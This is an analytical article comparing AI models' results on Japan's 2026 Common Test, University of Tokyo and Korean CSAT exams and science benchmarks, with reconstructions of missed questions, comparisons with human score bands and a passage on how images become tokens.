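GPT-5.2 Thinking may have missed the questions that candidates found hardest, but we can't tell from its rounded score of 90 percent. The hardest classical Chinese question carries 5 marks and the two hardest classical Japanese questions carry 8 each. If it missed only those three, it would lose 21 marks and score 89.5 percent, which rounds to 90. It would get the same score if it missed only three 7-mark questions on the argumentative text.

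Results on the other papers suggest that what candidates find hard is a poor guide to what the model finds hard. In Mathematics I and A, the model got every unit right, including the one that more than 97 percent of candidates got wrong. Candidates struggle with the classical parts of the Japanese paper partly because they have studied the old grammar for only a few years, whereas a language model has usually trained on a great deal of Chinese and plenty of classical Japanese with commentary. The model may therefore have made more of its errors on the modern texts, but this is a guess.

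### Three wrong answers in geography

The geography paper has 30 questions, ten worth 4 marks and twenty worth 3. The model lost 9 marks, so it must have missed three 3-mark questions, because no other combination adds up to 9. It got the other 27 questions right.

One of those ten was the hardest question on the paper, which only 26.22 percent of candidates answered correctly. The fourth and fifth hardest, with success rates of 40.53 and 44.73 percent, also carry 4 marks. The model may still have got the second and third hardest wrong, which carry 3 marks each, but it cannot simply have missed the questions that candidates found hardest.

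Bursa reports that, in Nikkei's analysis, the models read standard geometric shapes and graphs correctly but lost marks on questions about world maps, which suggests trouble with irregular graphics. Segye Ilbo's account of the same analysis instead names the questions with prefecture maps and graphs, so the two accounts may refer to different questions. Both cover all three models, which lost a total of 55 marks on this paper. GPT-5.2 Thinking lost only 9 of those, so the analysis rests mostly on the other two models' mistakes and may explain GPT-5.2 Thinking's three errors less well.

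A question that combines a graph with a map is demanding, as an invented example shows. Suppose a graph divides the farm income of four unnamed prefectures among rice, vegetables, fruit and livestock, and a map of Japan shades every prefecture by the average age of its farmers. The question asks which of the four has the oldest farmers.

1. Work out which prefecture each bar stands for. A bar that is mostly fruit might be Wakayama or Yamanashi.
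2. Find the four prefectures on the map, which has no names on it.
3. Match the shade of each one to the key.
4. Compare the four values and choose the option.

The first step requires knowledge of Japan, the second requires both knowledge and accurate vision, and the third depends almost entirely on vision. A mistake at any step can lead to a wrong option, and the answer sheet doesn't show which step failed.

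### How a map becomes tokens

Software divides a language model's input into small units called tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. Images need more preparation, and the details differ between models. The sizes below are only illustrative, and GPT-5.2 Thinking may well use smaller ones.

First, the software shrinks the image if it exceeds a size limit. A full page scanned at 300 dots per inch is about 3,500 pixels tall. If the limit is 1,024 pixels, a label 2 millimetres high shrinks from about 24 pixels to 7. Seven pixels may be enough for a digit, but many kanji become illegible.

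Next, the software cuts the page image into a grid of square patches, perhaps 16 pixels on a side, which gives about 2,900 patches. A neural network turns each patch's pixels into a list of numbers, then adjusts each list using the others, so that a patch containing part of a line can be linked to the patch where the line continues. The language model receives these lists as tokens alongside the tokens of the question.

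On a map of Japan 10 centimetres tall, a small prefecture such as Osaka would now be about 10 pixels wide, less than a single patch. The patch would also include parts of neighbouring prefectures, the borders between them and perhaps some sea. The model has to record all those colours, and which side of each border they are on, in one list of numbers. If the list leaves any of this out, the model can't recover it by reasoning later, and would need tools to crop and enlarge the original picture.

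Standard figures lose less in this process. A bar chart has straight edges that run across many patches, and a model can check the height of each bar against a numbered axis. Most standard figures can also be put into words without losing anything that matters. For example, "a right-angled triangle with short sides of 3 and 4" gives a model all it needs to keep reasoning. A coastline has no such short description, and a map with 47 shaded areas needs 47 separate facts. A model that read each shade correctly 98 percent of the time would still get about one prefecture wrong per map.

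This account of the geography errors is plausible and fits the full marks on papers with graphs and curve sketches, but it is unproven for the three questions that GPT-5.2 Thinking missed. The model could have read the maps perfectly but known too little about the places on them. Replacing each map with a table of its values and asking the question again would help to separate the two explanations. If the model then answered correctly, the 
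trouble was in reading the map.

### A benchmark from Japanese middle schools

Takami, Tateisi and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with other Japanese exam questions. In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions*, they tested how well models answer questions from the National Assessment of Academic Ability with and without the accompanying images. The education ministry gives this assessment to all pupils in the final years of elementary and middle school.

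The benchmark contains all 44 published middle-school questions from 2022: 21 in science, 14 in mathematics and 9 in Japanese. The researchers retyped the text in its proper reading order, kept the figures as separate image files, and attached the official statistics on the answers of 928,509 pupils. They tested eleven models, nine of them commercial, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but not GPT-5.2. The models had to answer without explaining their answers.

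Twenty of the questions are multiple choice, like most of the Common Test. The table shows the nine commercial models' combined answers to these questions, converted from the average scores in the paper.

| Subject | Multiple-choice questions | Right with images | Right without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 11 | 64 of 99 | 53 of 99 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 30 of 36 | 28 of 36 |
| Japanese | 5 | 37 of 45 | 39 of 45 |

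In science, the images clearly helped, so the models did extract useful information from them, though not all of it. Among the science questions that pupils often got wrong, the models' results varied most on those that required reading a diagram or a scale, or combining several panels. In mathematics, many models failed a question that depends on reading a histogram. This seems to conflict with Nikkei's finding that models read standard graphs correctly, although most of the models in the benchmark were older than those in Nikkei's test.

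The models made their strangest mistakes on the Japanese questions. They did especially badly on one that shows a handwritten kanji and asks why it looks unbalanced, which requires attention to the position and proportions of the strokes. When asked to quote a sentence from an image, some made up a plausible one instead. A model might make the same mistake with a map, describing a plausible pattern, such as older farmers in remote prefectures, without reading the shading.

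Written answers in Japanese were also weak. Two of the researchers marked them and accepted between 25 and 37.5 percent of each commercial model's answers, compared with 71.2 percent for pupils. But there were only four such questions, and the Common Test requires no writing. On the multiple-choice questions in Japanese, the same models were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent in science. The benchmark therefore gives little reason to think that multiple-choice Japanese is unusually hard for models.

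The study has other limits as a guide to the Common Test. Its questions are for 14- and 15-year-olds and had been public since 2022, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Takami and colleagues also note that they used a single year of one national assessment. Their results make it more credible that GPT-5.2 Thinking's geography errors came from misreading images, but they do not measure how often it misreads a map.

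### What could have gone wrong in Japanese

Pictures can account for very little of the marks lost in Japanese. Obunsha counts one figure and no graphs in the 2026 practical text, which is worth only 20 marks.

The way the Japanese paper is printed is a more likely explanation. Most of its text runs in vertical columns from right to left, with small pronunciation guides beside some characters and reading marks in the classical Chinese. A model given images of the pages had to work out the order of the columns and recognise the characters, guides and marks. Takami and colleagues suggest that vertical, multi-column text inside images is one reason the images did not help in Japanese. Their evidence is thin, because the difference was two answers out of 45 and they had retyped the main text, so the models did not have to read it from the page.

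It is conjecture that vertical print caused the model to lose marks in Japanese, because it is not known whether LifePrompt supplied the paper as images or as text. If it supplied typed text, the vertical print could not have caused errors. If it supplied images, the model must still have read most of the columns correctly, because it got at least 29 of the 37 answers right. An occasional misread character need not matter, because the rest of the sentence usually makes clear what it should be.

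The length of the texts seems unlikely to explain the low score. IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan’s university entrance exams* (2026) takes the score as a sign that the model still has trouble organising and synthesising complex written Japanese. If that trouble comes from length, the model should also have struggled with the Japanese history paper, which is full of documents too, but it missed only one of the 33 scoring units there. It missed none of the 32 in politics and economics. OpenAI also advertised GPT-5.2 as better than its predecessors at understanding long contexts, and a few pages of fiction are short by that standard.

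The model also missed only one question in English reading, but that result is only partly comparable with its Japanese score. The English paper is for people learning a foreign language, while the Japanese paper has to distinguish between native speakers, so its texts and answer options are much subtler.

That leaves the answer choices. In another invented example, a widow's son takes over the family shop and paints his own name over his father's on the sign. The widow looks at the sign for a while and remarks that it will rain tonight. The question is what she feels.

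1. She is proud of her son and talks about the weather because she finds praise embarrassing.
2. She accepts that the shop is now her son's, but the loss of her husband's name hurts, and she avoids saying so.
3. She is angry that her son did not ask her first, and she changes the subject to punish him.
4. She accepts that the shop is now her son's and worries that the rain will spoil his work on the sign.

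All four options fit the remark, and two begin with the same words. A careful reader splits each option into claims and looks for support for each one elsewhere in the story. If an earlier scene shows her polishing the old sign every morning, option 2 becomes the strongest. But the reader has to judge how much support is enough, and a model may pick a reading that the examiners consider slightly too strong.

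This explanation best fits the pattern of scores across subjects, though only the model's working on the missed questions could confirm it. Candidates did best on the fiction, earning nearly 70 percent of the marks, so if the model lost marks there, its difficulties were quite different from theirs.

Answer choices can also help a model. 장 (2026), in *지문없이 문제만 보여줬는데도…AI, 수능 문제 다 맞혀냈다*, describes a November 2026 trial in which the Korean newspaper Herald Business gave an AI four questions from the previous year's Korean-language paper of South Korea's CSAT. The newspaper included the answer options but left out the literary works the questions were about. The AI answered all four correctly. With five options per question, random guessing would do that about once in 625 attempts.

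The AI reached its answers by reasoning from the options, which reveal something about the work they describe. But the exam was a year old and its answer key was public, so the AI may also have remembered the answers or recognised the works. Four questions are too few to tell. If models rely on clues in the wording, they should do well on most reading questions and fail on those where the examiners made a wrong option sound as natural as the right one. Nobody has shown that GPT-5.2 Thinking relied on such clues in January.

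More recent models have done better on papers of this kind. *수능 국어 문제 AI한테 던져줬더니 단 '2분' 만에 만점 맞았다* (김, 2026) reports that when a Korean news site tried the new CSAT paper in November 2026, Claude answered all 56 questions in the Korean-language booklet correctly in two minutes, while ChatGPT scored 76. The free ChatGPT that Jung tested the next day got every English reading question right. The two versions of ChatGPT may have been different, but the gap resembles the one in Japan, where GPT-5.2 Thinking also did better in English than in the candidates' own language. Claude's full marks, like those of OpenAI's Astra on the same exam, suggest that the best models can now handle long passages and closely worded options. The Korean exam prints its text horizontally, so these results don't show how well the models read vertical print.

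## GPT-5.2 Thinking, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude compared

All three models in the January test lost marks in geography, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored 72 percent, losing three times as many marks as GPT-5.2 Thinking. Claude's average over the 15 subjects, rounded to 91, is probably between 90.5 and 91.4, because Bursa ranks Gemini 3.0 Pro second.

The reports give few subject scores for Gemini and Claude. The table shows the percentage scores that Segye Ilbo and Dong-A Ilbo took from Nikkei. It omits the other subjects in which GPT-5.2 Thinking got full marks.

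| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics I and A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Public affairs, politics and economics | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic biology | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Japanese history | 97 | not reported | not reported |
| English | 96.5 | not reported | not reported |
| Geography | 91 | 82 | 72 |
| Japanese | 90 | not reported | not reported |
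| Physics | not reported | 81 | not reported |
| Average of 15 subjects | 96.9 | 91.4 | 91 |

Dong-A Ilbo gives these three subjects only as examples, so Gemini and Claude may have earned full marks in others too. In Mathematics I and A, both must have solved the last unit of the triangle question, which fewer than 3 percent of candidates got right.

### What the 5.5-point gap consists of

If the testers added up marks, as the published scores suggest, GPT-5.2 Thinking led Gemini 3.0 Pro by about 82 marks. At 3 to 5 marks a question, Gemini got roughly 16 to 27 more questions wrong. It lost nearly three times as many marks as GPT-5.2 Thinking, so the gap looks larger when measured in errors.

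Gemini lost 37 marks in physics and geography. If the reconstruction is right, GPT-5.2 Thinking lost between 9 and 17 in the same subjects, so the two subjects account for 20 to 28 marks of the gap between the models, or about a quarter to a third of it.

The rest must come from smaller losses in many places. Gemini lost about 92 marks in the ten subjects on the reconstructed list other than physics, geography and the three papers with full marks. If it did as badly in Japanese as in geography, that would account for 36 of the 92, leaving 56 lost across the other nine subjects. GPT-5.2 Thinking lost only 29 to 38 marks in all ten. Without physics and geography it would still be 4 to 5 points ahead, so its lead doesn't depend on one or two papers that happened to suit it.

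Gemini may have finished ahead of Claude only because Claude made about three extra mistakes in geography. In the other 14 subjects, Gemini lost 111 marks and Claude lost between 101 and 114, so Claude may well have done better than Gemini in those.

GPT-5.2 Thinking's longer answering times may explain part of its lead. But answering time also depends on how fast each company's computers generate text, so it's a poor measure of how much reasoning each model did. According to Segye Ilbo, LifePrompt's Satoshi Endo concluded from the difference in speed that companies should use OpenAI's model for financial and legal work that needs precision, and Google's and Anthropic's for tasks where speed matters, such as summarising documents. But users can change both a model's speed and its accuracy. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* lists five levels of reasoning for GPT-5.2, from none to extra high. Nobody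 has published scores on the January exam for Gemini and Claude when given as much time as GPT-5.2 Thinking took.

### How far one exam can rank models

GPT-5.2 had no lead over Gemini on a broader set of tests. The testing firm Artificial Analysis averages ten benchmarks into an index, and *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports that GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning level and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 73 on it. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70. The index doesn't contradict the January result, because it covers other skills, including a good deal of programming. But the tie suggests that GPT-5.2 Thinking was better at this exam, in Japanese and under these conditions, rather than better in general.

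In Toyo Keizai's *AIも間違えた2026共通テストの問題。生成AIが得意の数学で満点を取れなかった理由を東大院生が解説*, a University of Tokyo graduate student describes giving GPT-5.2 the mathematics questions from the 2026 Common Test. The model fell short of the full marks it earned in LifePrompt's run. A lower reasoning level, a misread figure or chance could each explain the difference.

*User-Grounded Fidelity Probes* (Higashida, 2026) shows how easily chance can look like a ranking. Higashida, of Osaka University, had several models write programs and scored the models by running those programs. After one attempt each, three Claude models of the same generation seemed to get more capable with size. After five attempts each, the difference between them was gone. The full set of models still differed in reliability, and only OpenAI's GPT-5 passed the hardest level all five times.

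The Common Test has several hundred questions, so chance affects its results much less than it affects results from a few programming tasks. GPT-5.2 Thinking's first place is therefore fairly secure for those three versions with those settings.

### Toshin's test on the University of Tokyo's exam

The exam-preparation chain Toshin got the opposite order when it gave three models the University of Tokyo's second-stage exam of 25 and 26 February 2026, five weeks after the Common Test. Claude Opus 4.6 came first, Gemini 3.1 Pro second and GPT-5.2 last in both the humanities and the science papers. All three scored above 80 percent in both, and Claude's best result was close to 90 percent, according to Toshin's news release of 3 March 2026.

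Toshin ran the test as soon as each exam ended, before answers could spread online. Its staff typed out the questions and supplied the figures as images. If a question had no set answer length, they calculated one from the answer sheet, at 30 characters a line. On the same day, they wrote reference answers and a marking scheme with partial credit, and used the scheme to mark the AI models' answers.

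All three models got full marks in humanities mathematics, so that paper didn't affect their ranking. They had more trouble with questions that required reading a figure. One question asked candidates to draw a region on a plane, and Claude worked out the formulas but couldn't produce the drawing. In Japanese history, candidates have to read historical sources and explain them in the terms historians use, but the models tended only to summarise them.

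Toshin sells courses that use AI and advertises them in the release, so it has a reason to present AI as impressive. It has no obvious reason to favour Claude, since it says it doesn't want to depend on any single model.

The simplest explanation for the new order is that Anthropic and Google had both released their models in February, while GPT-5.2 dated from December. Toshin compared the best models available on the day, which is what users want to know, but its test can't show whether Claude Opus 4.5 would also have beaten GPT-5.2.

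황 (2026) reports in *2년 전엔 탈락했는데…챗GPT, 도쿄대 입시 ‘수석 합격’ 점수 받아* that GPT-5.2 Thinking again came first in LifePrompt's own test on the same University of Tokyo papers, ahead of the older rivals, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5. Written answers alone therefore can't have reversed the order. They may still have narrowed the gap, because Nikkei found Google's model relatively strong in Japanese and history and OpenAI's strongest in mathematics and science, according to Segye Ilbo's *도쿄대 시험 앞에 선 챗GPT…2년 만에 달라진 결과*.

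Gemini 3.0 Pro may have nearly matched GPT-5.2 Thinking on the second-stage papers. GPT-5.2 Thinking led by 7 points in science, but LifePrompt's totals include the Common Test, which the University of Tokyo scales to 110 of its 550 points. If LifePrompt carried over the January averages, about 6 of those 7 points came from the Common Test. A modest improvement from Gemini 3.0 to 3.1 would then have been enough to put Gemini ahead.

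Claude had a much larger gap to close. Its science total in LifePrompt's test was at least 50 points below GPT-5.2 Thinking's, and only 6 or 7 of those points came from the Common Test. To catch up, Claude had to gain about 10 percentage points on the second-stage papers. The new version alone may account for that gain, but differences in how the two tests were run probably contributed.

The results for GPT-5.2 point the same way. Without the Common Test part, LifePrompt's totals leave it with about 90 percent on the science papers and 78 percent on the humanities papers. In Toshin's test it scored below 90 in science and above 80 in the humanities. The questions were the same, so something else about the tests must have mattered:

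- **Marking.** Teachers from Kawaijuku marked the written answers for LifePrompt, and Toshin used its own staff and scheme. Two markers can easily disagree about how much credit a history essay deserves for a point it only half makes.
- **Input.** LifePrompt turned the exam's PDF files into images, whereas Toshin typed out the text. Typed text spares a model the vertical columns of the Japanese and history papers, which might explain the better humanities score.
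- **Reasoning level.** Toshin's release says "GPT (5.2)" without naming the Thinking version. It also says that the models finished even mathematics in under 20 minutes, whereas GPT-5.2 Thinking seems to have needed 40 minutes or more for its slowest papers in January. Toshin may have used a setting with less reasoning.

It isn't possible to say how much each of these contributed. Measuring this would require giving the old and new versions the same files and settings, and having one group of markers grade all the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

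### South Korea's exam in November 2026

By November the three companies had replaced all the models from the January test. In Jung's CSAT trial, the paid Claude model Opus 5.5, set to "High" effort, answered all 74 questions correctly and reported taking less than five minutes.

The free ChatGPT's score of 32 out of 46 in mathematics is a less reliable measure of its ability than it seems, because ChatGPT gave only two wrong answers and marked the other 12 as unconfirmed. Of the 34 answers it committed to, 32 were right. Claude used tools. The formulas in the PDF came out as garbled text, so it converted the pages into images and read those. It also wrote short programs for two probability questions to count every possible case. The free version of Perplexity, an AI search service, scored 71 out of 74. It left two questions blank because it couldn't recover a chart and a graph from the files.

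Other journalists tried ChatGPT on the same exam that week. 정 reports in *10분 만에 푼 국영수 '만점'…"지금의 수능, 더는 안돼* that the Korean broadcaster SBS used OpenAI's latest model. For *AI안경 쓰고 수능 풀어보니… 수학 15분 만에 풀고 90점 획득*, a Segye Ilbo reporter wore camera glasses that sent photographs of the pages to ChatGPT. 김 describes a test by the broadcaster JTBC in which ChatGPT, also the free version, scored 76 in Korean and Claude got full marks.

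| What the testers called ChatGPT | How it received the questions | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's latest model | not reported | full marks in Korean, mathematics and English | 정 |
| ChatGPT connected to camera glasses | photographs of printed pages | 90 in mathematics, 84 in Korean | Segye Ilbo |
| Free version | exam papers, probably as PDF files | 32 of 46 in mathematics, 28 of 28 in English | Jung |
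| Free version | not reported | 76 in Korean | 김 |

In Korean, results under a single product name range from 76 to 100, a spread more than four times the gap between GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini in January. The quality of the input also matters. With the camera glasses, the large pages of the Korean paper didn't fit into one photograph and some of the text was cut off or blurred, so the model may have got some questions wrong because it couldn't read them.

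The choice of version can matter more than a year of progress. According to *AI가 만점 받는 시험평가 방식 전면개편해야* (박, 2026), a Chungnam National University report found that models available a year earlier could already get full marks on the previous CSAT's mathematics paper. The free ChatGPT of November 2026 fell well short of full marks on the new paper, although the exam and conditions were different.

Exams like these now barely separate the best models. In the SBS test, Google's Gemini Neon missed only two English questions, while OpenAI's model missed none. According to 오마이뉴스's *3년 전 수능, AI로 의대 합격?* (2026), Kim Si-ho of Yonsei University and a colleague had already found that GPT-5.5 scored 446.5 out of 450 on the previous year's CSAT. When scores are this high, a single misread chart can decide the order, and so can a model's willingness to answer. *Near-Saturation Accuracy and Safety-Driven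 Refusals of Frontier Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) tested four models on the 345 questions of a Japanese licensing exam for pharmacists and counted refusals, including those made on safety grounds, as wrong answers.

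## The model's scores beside those of human candidates

GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 97 in English reading, which was only just enough to put it in the top 4 percent of candidates, whereas 82 would have been enough in Mathematics I and A. The usual comparison, 96.9 against an average of 58.1, doesn't show such differences between papers or how the model did against good candidates rather than average ones.

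### Averages and top bands

The exam's organiser divides the candidates in each subject into nine score bands called stanines. Band 9, the highest, holds about 4 percent of candidates. Band 8 holds the next 7 percent and band 7 the next 12. Universities can require a certain band for entry, but Obunsha found only two, Chiba and Tottori, that currently do.

The table shows the model's scores from the news reports beside the confirmed averages and the lowest scores in band 9. It covers the 15 subjects on the reconstructed list, with English split into its two papers.

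| Subject | Marks available | Candidates' average | Lowest score in the top band | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 200 | 116.37 | 171 | about 180 |
| English reading | 100 | 62.81 | 97 | 97 |
| English listening | 100 | 54.65 | 87 | about 96 |
| Mathematics I and A | 100 | 47.20 | 82 | 100 |
| Mathematics II, B and C | 100 | 54.52 | 92 | 100 |
| Geography | 100 | 61.87 | 86 | 91 |
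| Japanese history | 100 | 62.29 | 91 | 97 |
| World history | 100 | 60.88 | 88 | not reported |
| Public affairs, politics and economics | 100 | 63.59 | 91 | 100 |
| Physics | 100 | 45.55 | 81 | not reported |
| Chemistry | 100 | 56.86 | 94 | 100 |
| Basic physics | 50 | 34.68 | 50 | 50 |
| Basic chemistry | 50 | 28.58 | 46 | not reported |
| Basic biology | 50 | 36.46 | 50 | 50 |
| Basic earth science | 50 | 28.17 | 43 | not reported |
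| Information I | 100 | 56.59 | 85 | 100 |

The model reached the top band in every subject with a known score. Even in Japanese, its worst subject, it scored about 9 marks above the band's lower limit. Roughly 17,500 human candidates were in the same band.

The model had no such margin in English reading, where scores from 92 to 96 fall in band 8 and one more wrong answer would have taken it out of the top band. The cutoff is even higher in basic physics and basic biology, where only full marks count as band 9. A candidate who lost 4 marks in basic physics dropped to band 7. About one candidate in 25 got full marks on each of these two papers, so they are the least remarkable of the model's nine full marks.

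The bands also change how the other two models' scores look. Gemini 3.0 Pro's 81 in physics was just enough for the top band, while its 82 in geography was only enough for band 8. Claude Opus 4.5's 72 in geography was well above the average of 61.87 but fell in band 6, with close to a quarter of the candidates in higher bands.

The lowest top-band scores for all 15 subjects add up to 1,334 of 1,500 marks, or 88.9 percent. A candidate who only just made the top band in every subject would therefore trail GPT-5.2 Thinking by 8 percentage points, while the average candidate trails it by 38.8. Such a candidate would be much rarer than one in 25, because few people are that good at every subject.

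### The admission estimate and the best applicants

Leaving out candidates who take only a few subjects hardly raises the human average. About 150,000 candidates with a full set of eight subjects sent their self-marked results to Kawaijuku. Among them, humanities candidates averaged 607.1 out of 1,000 and science candidates 614.2, according to Kawaijuku's *大学入学共通テスト、4人に3人が「時間が足りない」* (2026).

Applicants to the University of Tokyo are a much stronger group. IntelliNews reports that Kawaijuku estimates applicants to Humanities I need 89 percent for an even chance of admission. GPT-5.2 Thinking earned 97 percent on the subjects those applicants typically take. Kawaijuku's estimate is close to the sum of the top-band limits, which is 885 of 1,000 marks for a candidate who takes both history papers and two basic sciences. An applicant therefore needs to be around the top 4 percent in every subject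 to have an even chance.

The model's lead of 8 percentage points would be worth only 8.8 of the university's 550 points. The Common Test counts for 110 of those points, so 97 percent becomes 106.7 points and 89 percent becomes 97.9. In 2025 the average successful applicant to Humanities I finished about 23 points above the lowest-scoring one, so 8.8 points could decide a close case but couldn't make up for a weak second-stage exam.

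Kawaijuku's estimate is for human applicants, and people who do well on the Common Test also tend to write good answers in the second stage. A language model may not, so the estimate doesn't mean that the model has a better than even chance of admission.

The best applicants do as well on the Common Test as the model did. On the 2025 exam, the highest score among applicants to each of the University of Tokyo's six entry streams ranged from 973 to 990 out of 1,000 (University of Tokyo, 2025). On the papers science applicants typically take, GPT-5.2 Thinking would have earned between 955 and 975 in 2026, depending on its physics score and on whether it counted geography or politics and economics.

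The 2025 and 2026 results aren't quite comparable. Obunsha's average for a typical set of seven subjects fell from 59.5 percent in 2025 to 56.6 percent in 2026, and Kawaijuku counted about a third fewer candidates with 80 percent or more. The top human scores were therefore probably a little lower in 2026, and the model may have matched or passed them. Still, its result is within the range that a few exceptional 18-year-olds reach in one weekend of exams.

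### Two kinds of candidate

Human candidates sit the exam under a time limit. In the summer of 2026 Kawaijuku surveyed 1,000 first-year university students who had sat the January exam, and 75.8 percent agreed that it left them short of time. The share was 76.8 percent among those who had got into the universities of Tokyo and Kyoto. The most common reason was the length of the questions and source texts, followed by the amount of information in the figures.

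Of the respondents, 91.6 percent said the exam depends more on processing information than on basic academic ability. The survey excluded everyone who had failed to get a university place, and Kawaijuku used the results to advertise a mock exam. But the complaint about time is plausible, given how much reading the papers contain.

The candidates' average depends partly on how fast they read and calculate, whereas GPT-5.2 Thinking seems to have had more time than it needed. With unlimited time, candidates would surely earn more than 58.1 percent. The size of the gain is unknown and would vary by subject, because extra time helps candidates finish a calculation in Mathematics I and A but doesn't help with a forgotten fact in basic biology.

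Unlike a model, human candidates also get tired. A candidate with eight subjects spends 9 hours and 40 minutes answering questions over the two days, not counting breaks, and people make more mistakes when they are tired or nervous. Testers can start a new conversation with the model for each paper, so nothing carries over from one to the next.

Working from a printed exam may have favoured the human candidates, who see the page at full sharpness and can draw on a map or cross out an option. The model may have seen the page less sharply.

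Comparing averages understates how impressive the model's result is, because the model took so many subjects. It probably answered four subjects from geography, history and civics, twice as many as MEXT allows a candidate. A person would need several more years of school to study all 15 subjects, and 14 hours and 40 minutes to answer the papers. Candidates also choose papers that suit them, so the human average would be well below 58.1 if everyone had to take every subject.

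This choice also affects the bands. Three quarters of the candidates who take two full science papers combine physics with chemistry, typically because they want to study science or engineering. A score in the top 4 percent in physics therefore beats most of a group that is much stronger in science than the mostly humanities students who take basic biology.

Candidates also get used to the format by practising, though on far fewer past papers than the model has probably seen. In Kawaijuku's survey, 63.5 percent of respondents had started preparing for the Common Test by the end of their second year of high school. The figure was 76.8 percent among those who got into the University of Tokyo or Kyoto University. A Kyoto University student advised younger pupils that doing past papers and mock exams would let them solve the questions through familiarity alone.

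### Ability beyond the exam

A person who earns 97 percent on the Common Test can very probably write a decent history essay, because people who study history that thoroughly usually learn to explain it. Universities rely on such connections when they select students with a machine-marked exam, although under MEXT's exam rules the score is one aid to a broader judgement of an applicant's ability, motivation and aptitude. The connection between choosing the right option and writing a good answer is much less certain for a language model.

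LifePrompt tested GPT-5.2 Thinking on the University of Tokyo's second-stage papers and published the results in April 2026. With its Common Test marks included, the model scored 503 of 550 points in science and 452 in humanities, The Straits Times reports. The highest human totals were 453 in Science III, the medical stream, and 434 in Humanities III. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026) adds that the score in mathematics for science applicants rose to full marks from 38 of 120 the year before. The model also beat the top human totals at Kyoto University, by 37 points in law and 78 in medicine. But it earned only 25 percent on essay questions in subjects such as world history. A human candidate with the highest total in the country's hardest exam would be very unlikely to score so low on these questions, and the model's January score, which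 included 97 percent in Japanese history, did not reveal this weakness.

GPT-5.2 also did much worse on open-ended questions in the sciences. In *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark they built at OpenAI from new questions in physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-5.2 scored 77 percent on the part modelled on international science olympiads, which are competitions for high school students, and 25 percent on the part made of research tasks.

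The published olympiad part has 100 problems, written by former medallists and national team coaches. Each has a short answer, such as a number, a formula or a term. Scientists from doctoral candidates to professors designed the 60 research tasks, each meant to take a researcher at least three to five hours.

A FrontierScience task can be much more open-ended than a Common Test question. The polyimide question in the January chemistry paper asked only for the polymer's ingredients. A FrontierScience task about a polymer that might conduct electricity requires the model to explain why chemists make it in two stages, how the second stage works, which structural features affect its conductivity and why the approach matters. The task gives no answer options, and the model must decide what a complete answer should include.

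The 25 percent figure counts only answers that earned at least 7 out of 10 points. Each research task divides those points among separate requirements. A model that earned 6 points on every task would score zero, so GPT-5.2 may well have got much of the science right in tasks it failed. Another model, GPT-5, marked the answers.

Wang and colleagues also discarded or changed questions that OpenAI's internal models answered well, so both scores are lower than they would have been on an ordinary selection of similar problems. Research tasks are longer, harder and marked differently, so the fall from 77 to 25 percent can't be attributed to any one of these differences. It still shows that a model can get excellent results on questions with short, definite answers and often fail on longer scientific work.

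More reasoning raised GPT-5.2's scores on both parts of FrontierScience, but it still scored much lower on the research tasks than on the olympiad problems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* reports that GPT-5.2 went from 67.5 percent at a low reasoning level to 77 percent at the highest on the olympiad problems, and from 18 to 25 percent on the research tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71 and 18 percent, respectively. There are only 60 research tasks, so the difference between 25 and 18 percent is about four tasks, too few to rank the two models with confidence.

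### Where later models stand

Newer models have made quick progress on the research tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 33.0 percent in March 2026 and its Pro version 36.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro*. In August the developer Apodex reported 63.3 for its Agent Team, a system of several AI agents that work together. Apodex blocked websites that host the benchmarks, which suggests that its agents could otherwise search the web. OpenAI had tested GPT-5.2 without web access, so some of the improvement may come from search rather than better reasoning.

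In *ScienceArena* (2026), the top models earned scores equivalent to human medals on several international olympiad exams. The study tested fourteen recent models on official papers from science competitions and gave credit for the steps of a solution as well as the answer. Chemistry remained a weak point, although it was the models' best subject on FrontierScience. The format may explain the difference, since ScienceArena keeps the figures from the original papers, and common causes of failure included misreading figures and drawing molecules wrongly.

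OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, gives no FrontierScience score but includes results on two other science benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test, Astra scored 96.0 percent, slightly above the 94.6 percent of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The gain was much larger on Terminal-Bench Science, where the score rose from 22.4 to 64.6 percent. Researchers from fields including biology, physics and engineering built that benchmark with the Terminal-Bench team to measure how well AI agents from different companies carry out scientific work on a computer.

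Astra has also contributed to new mathematics. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that limit to 240. With Astra's help, OpenAI lowered it to 186.

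## Earlier machine attempts at the exam, from the Todai Robot Project to 2025

Noriko Arai, a mathematician at Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII), launched the Todai Robot Project in 2011 to find out whether a machine could win a place at the University of Tokyo, or "Todai" for short in Japanese. In 2016 the project's programs, built for the exam, scored 525 marks out of 950 on a mock version.

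Arai was mainly interested in jobs. In The Japan Times' *Robots challenged to pass Todai examination* (2014), she argues that nobody can design policy on education, labour or welfare without knowing where machines can outperform people. NII also hoped that a shared task would reunite AI research, which had split into separate specialities in the 1980s, according to NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013). The institute aimed for a high score on the National Center Test, the Common Test's predecessor, by 2016 and a pass in the University of Tokyo's exam in 2021.

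### A separate solver for each subject

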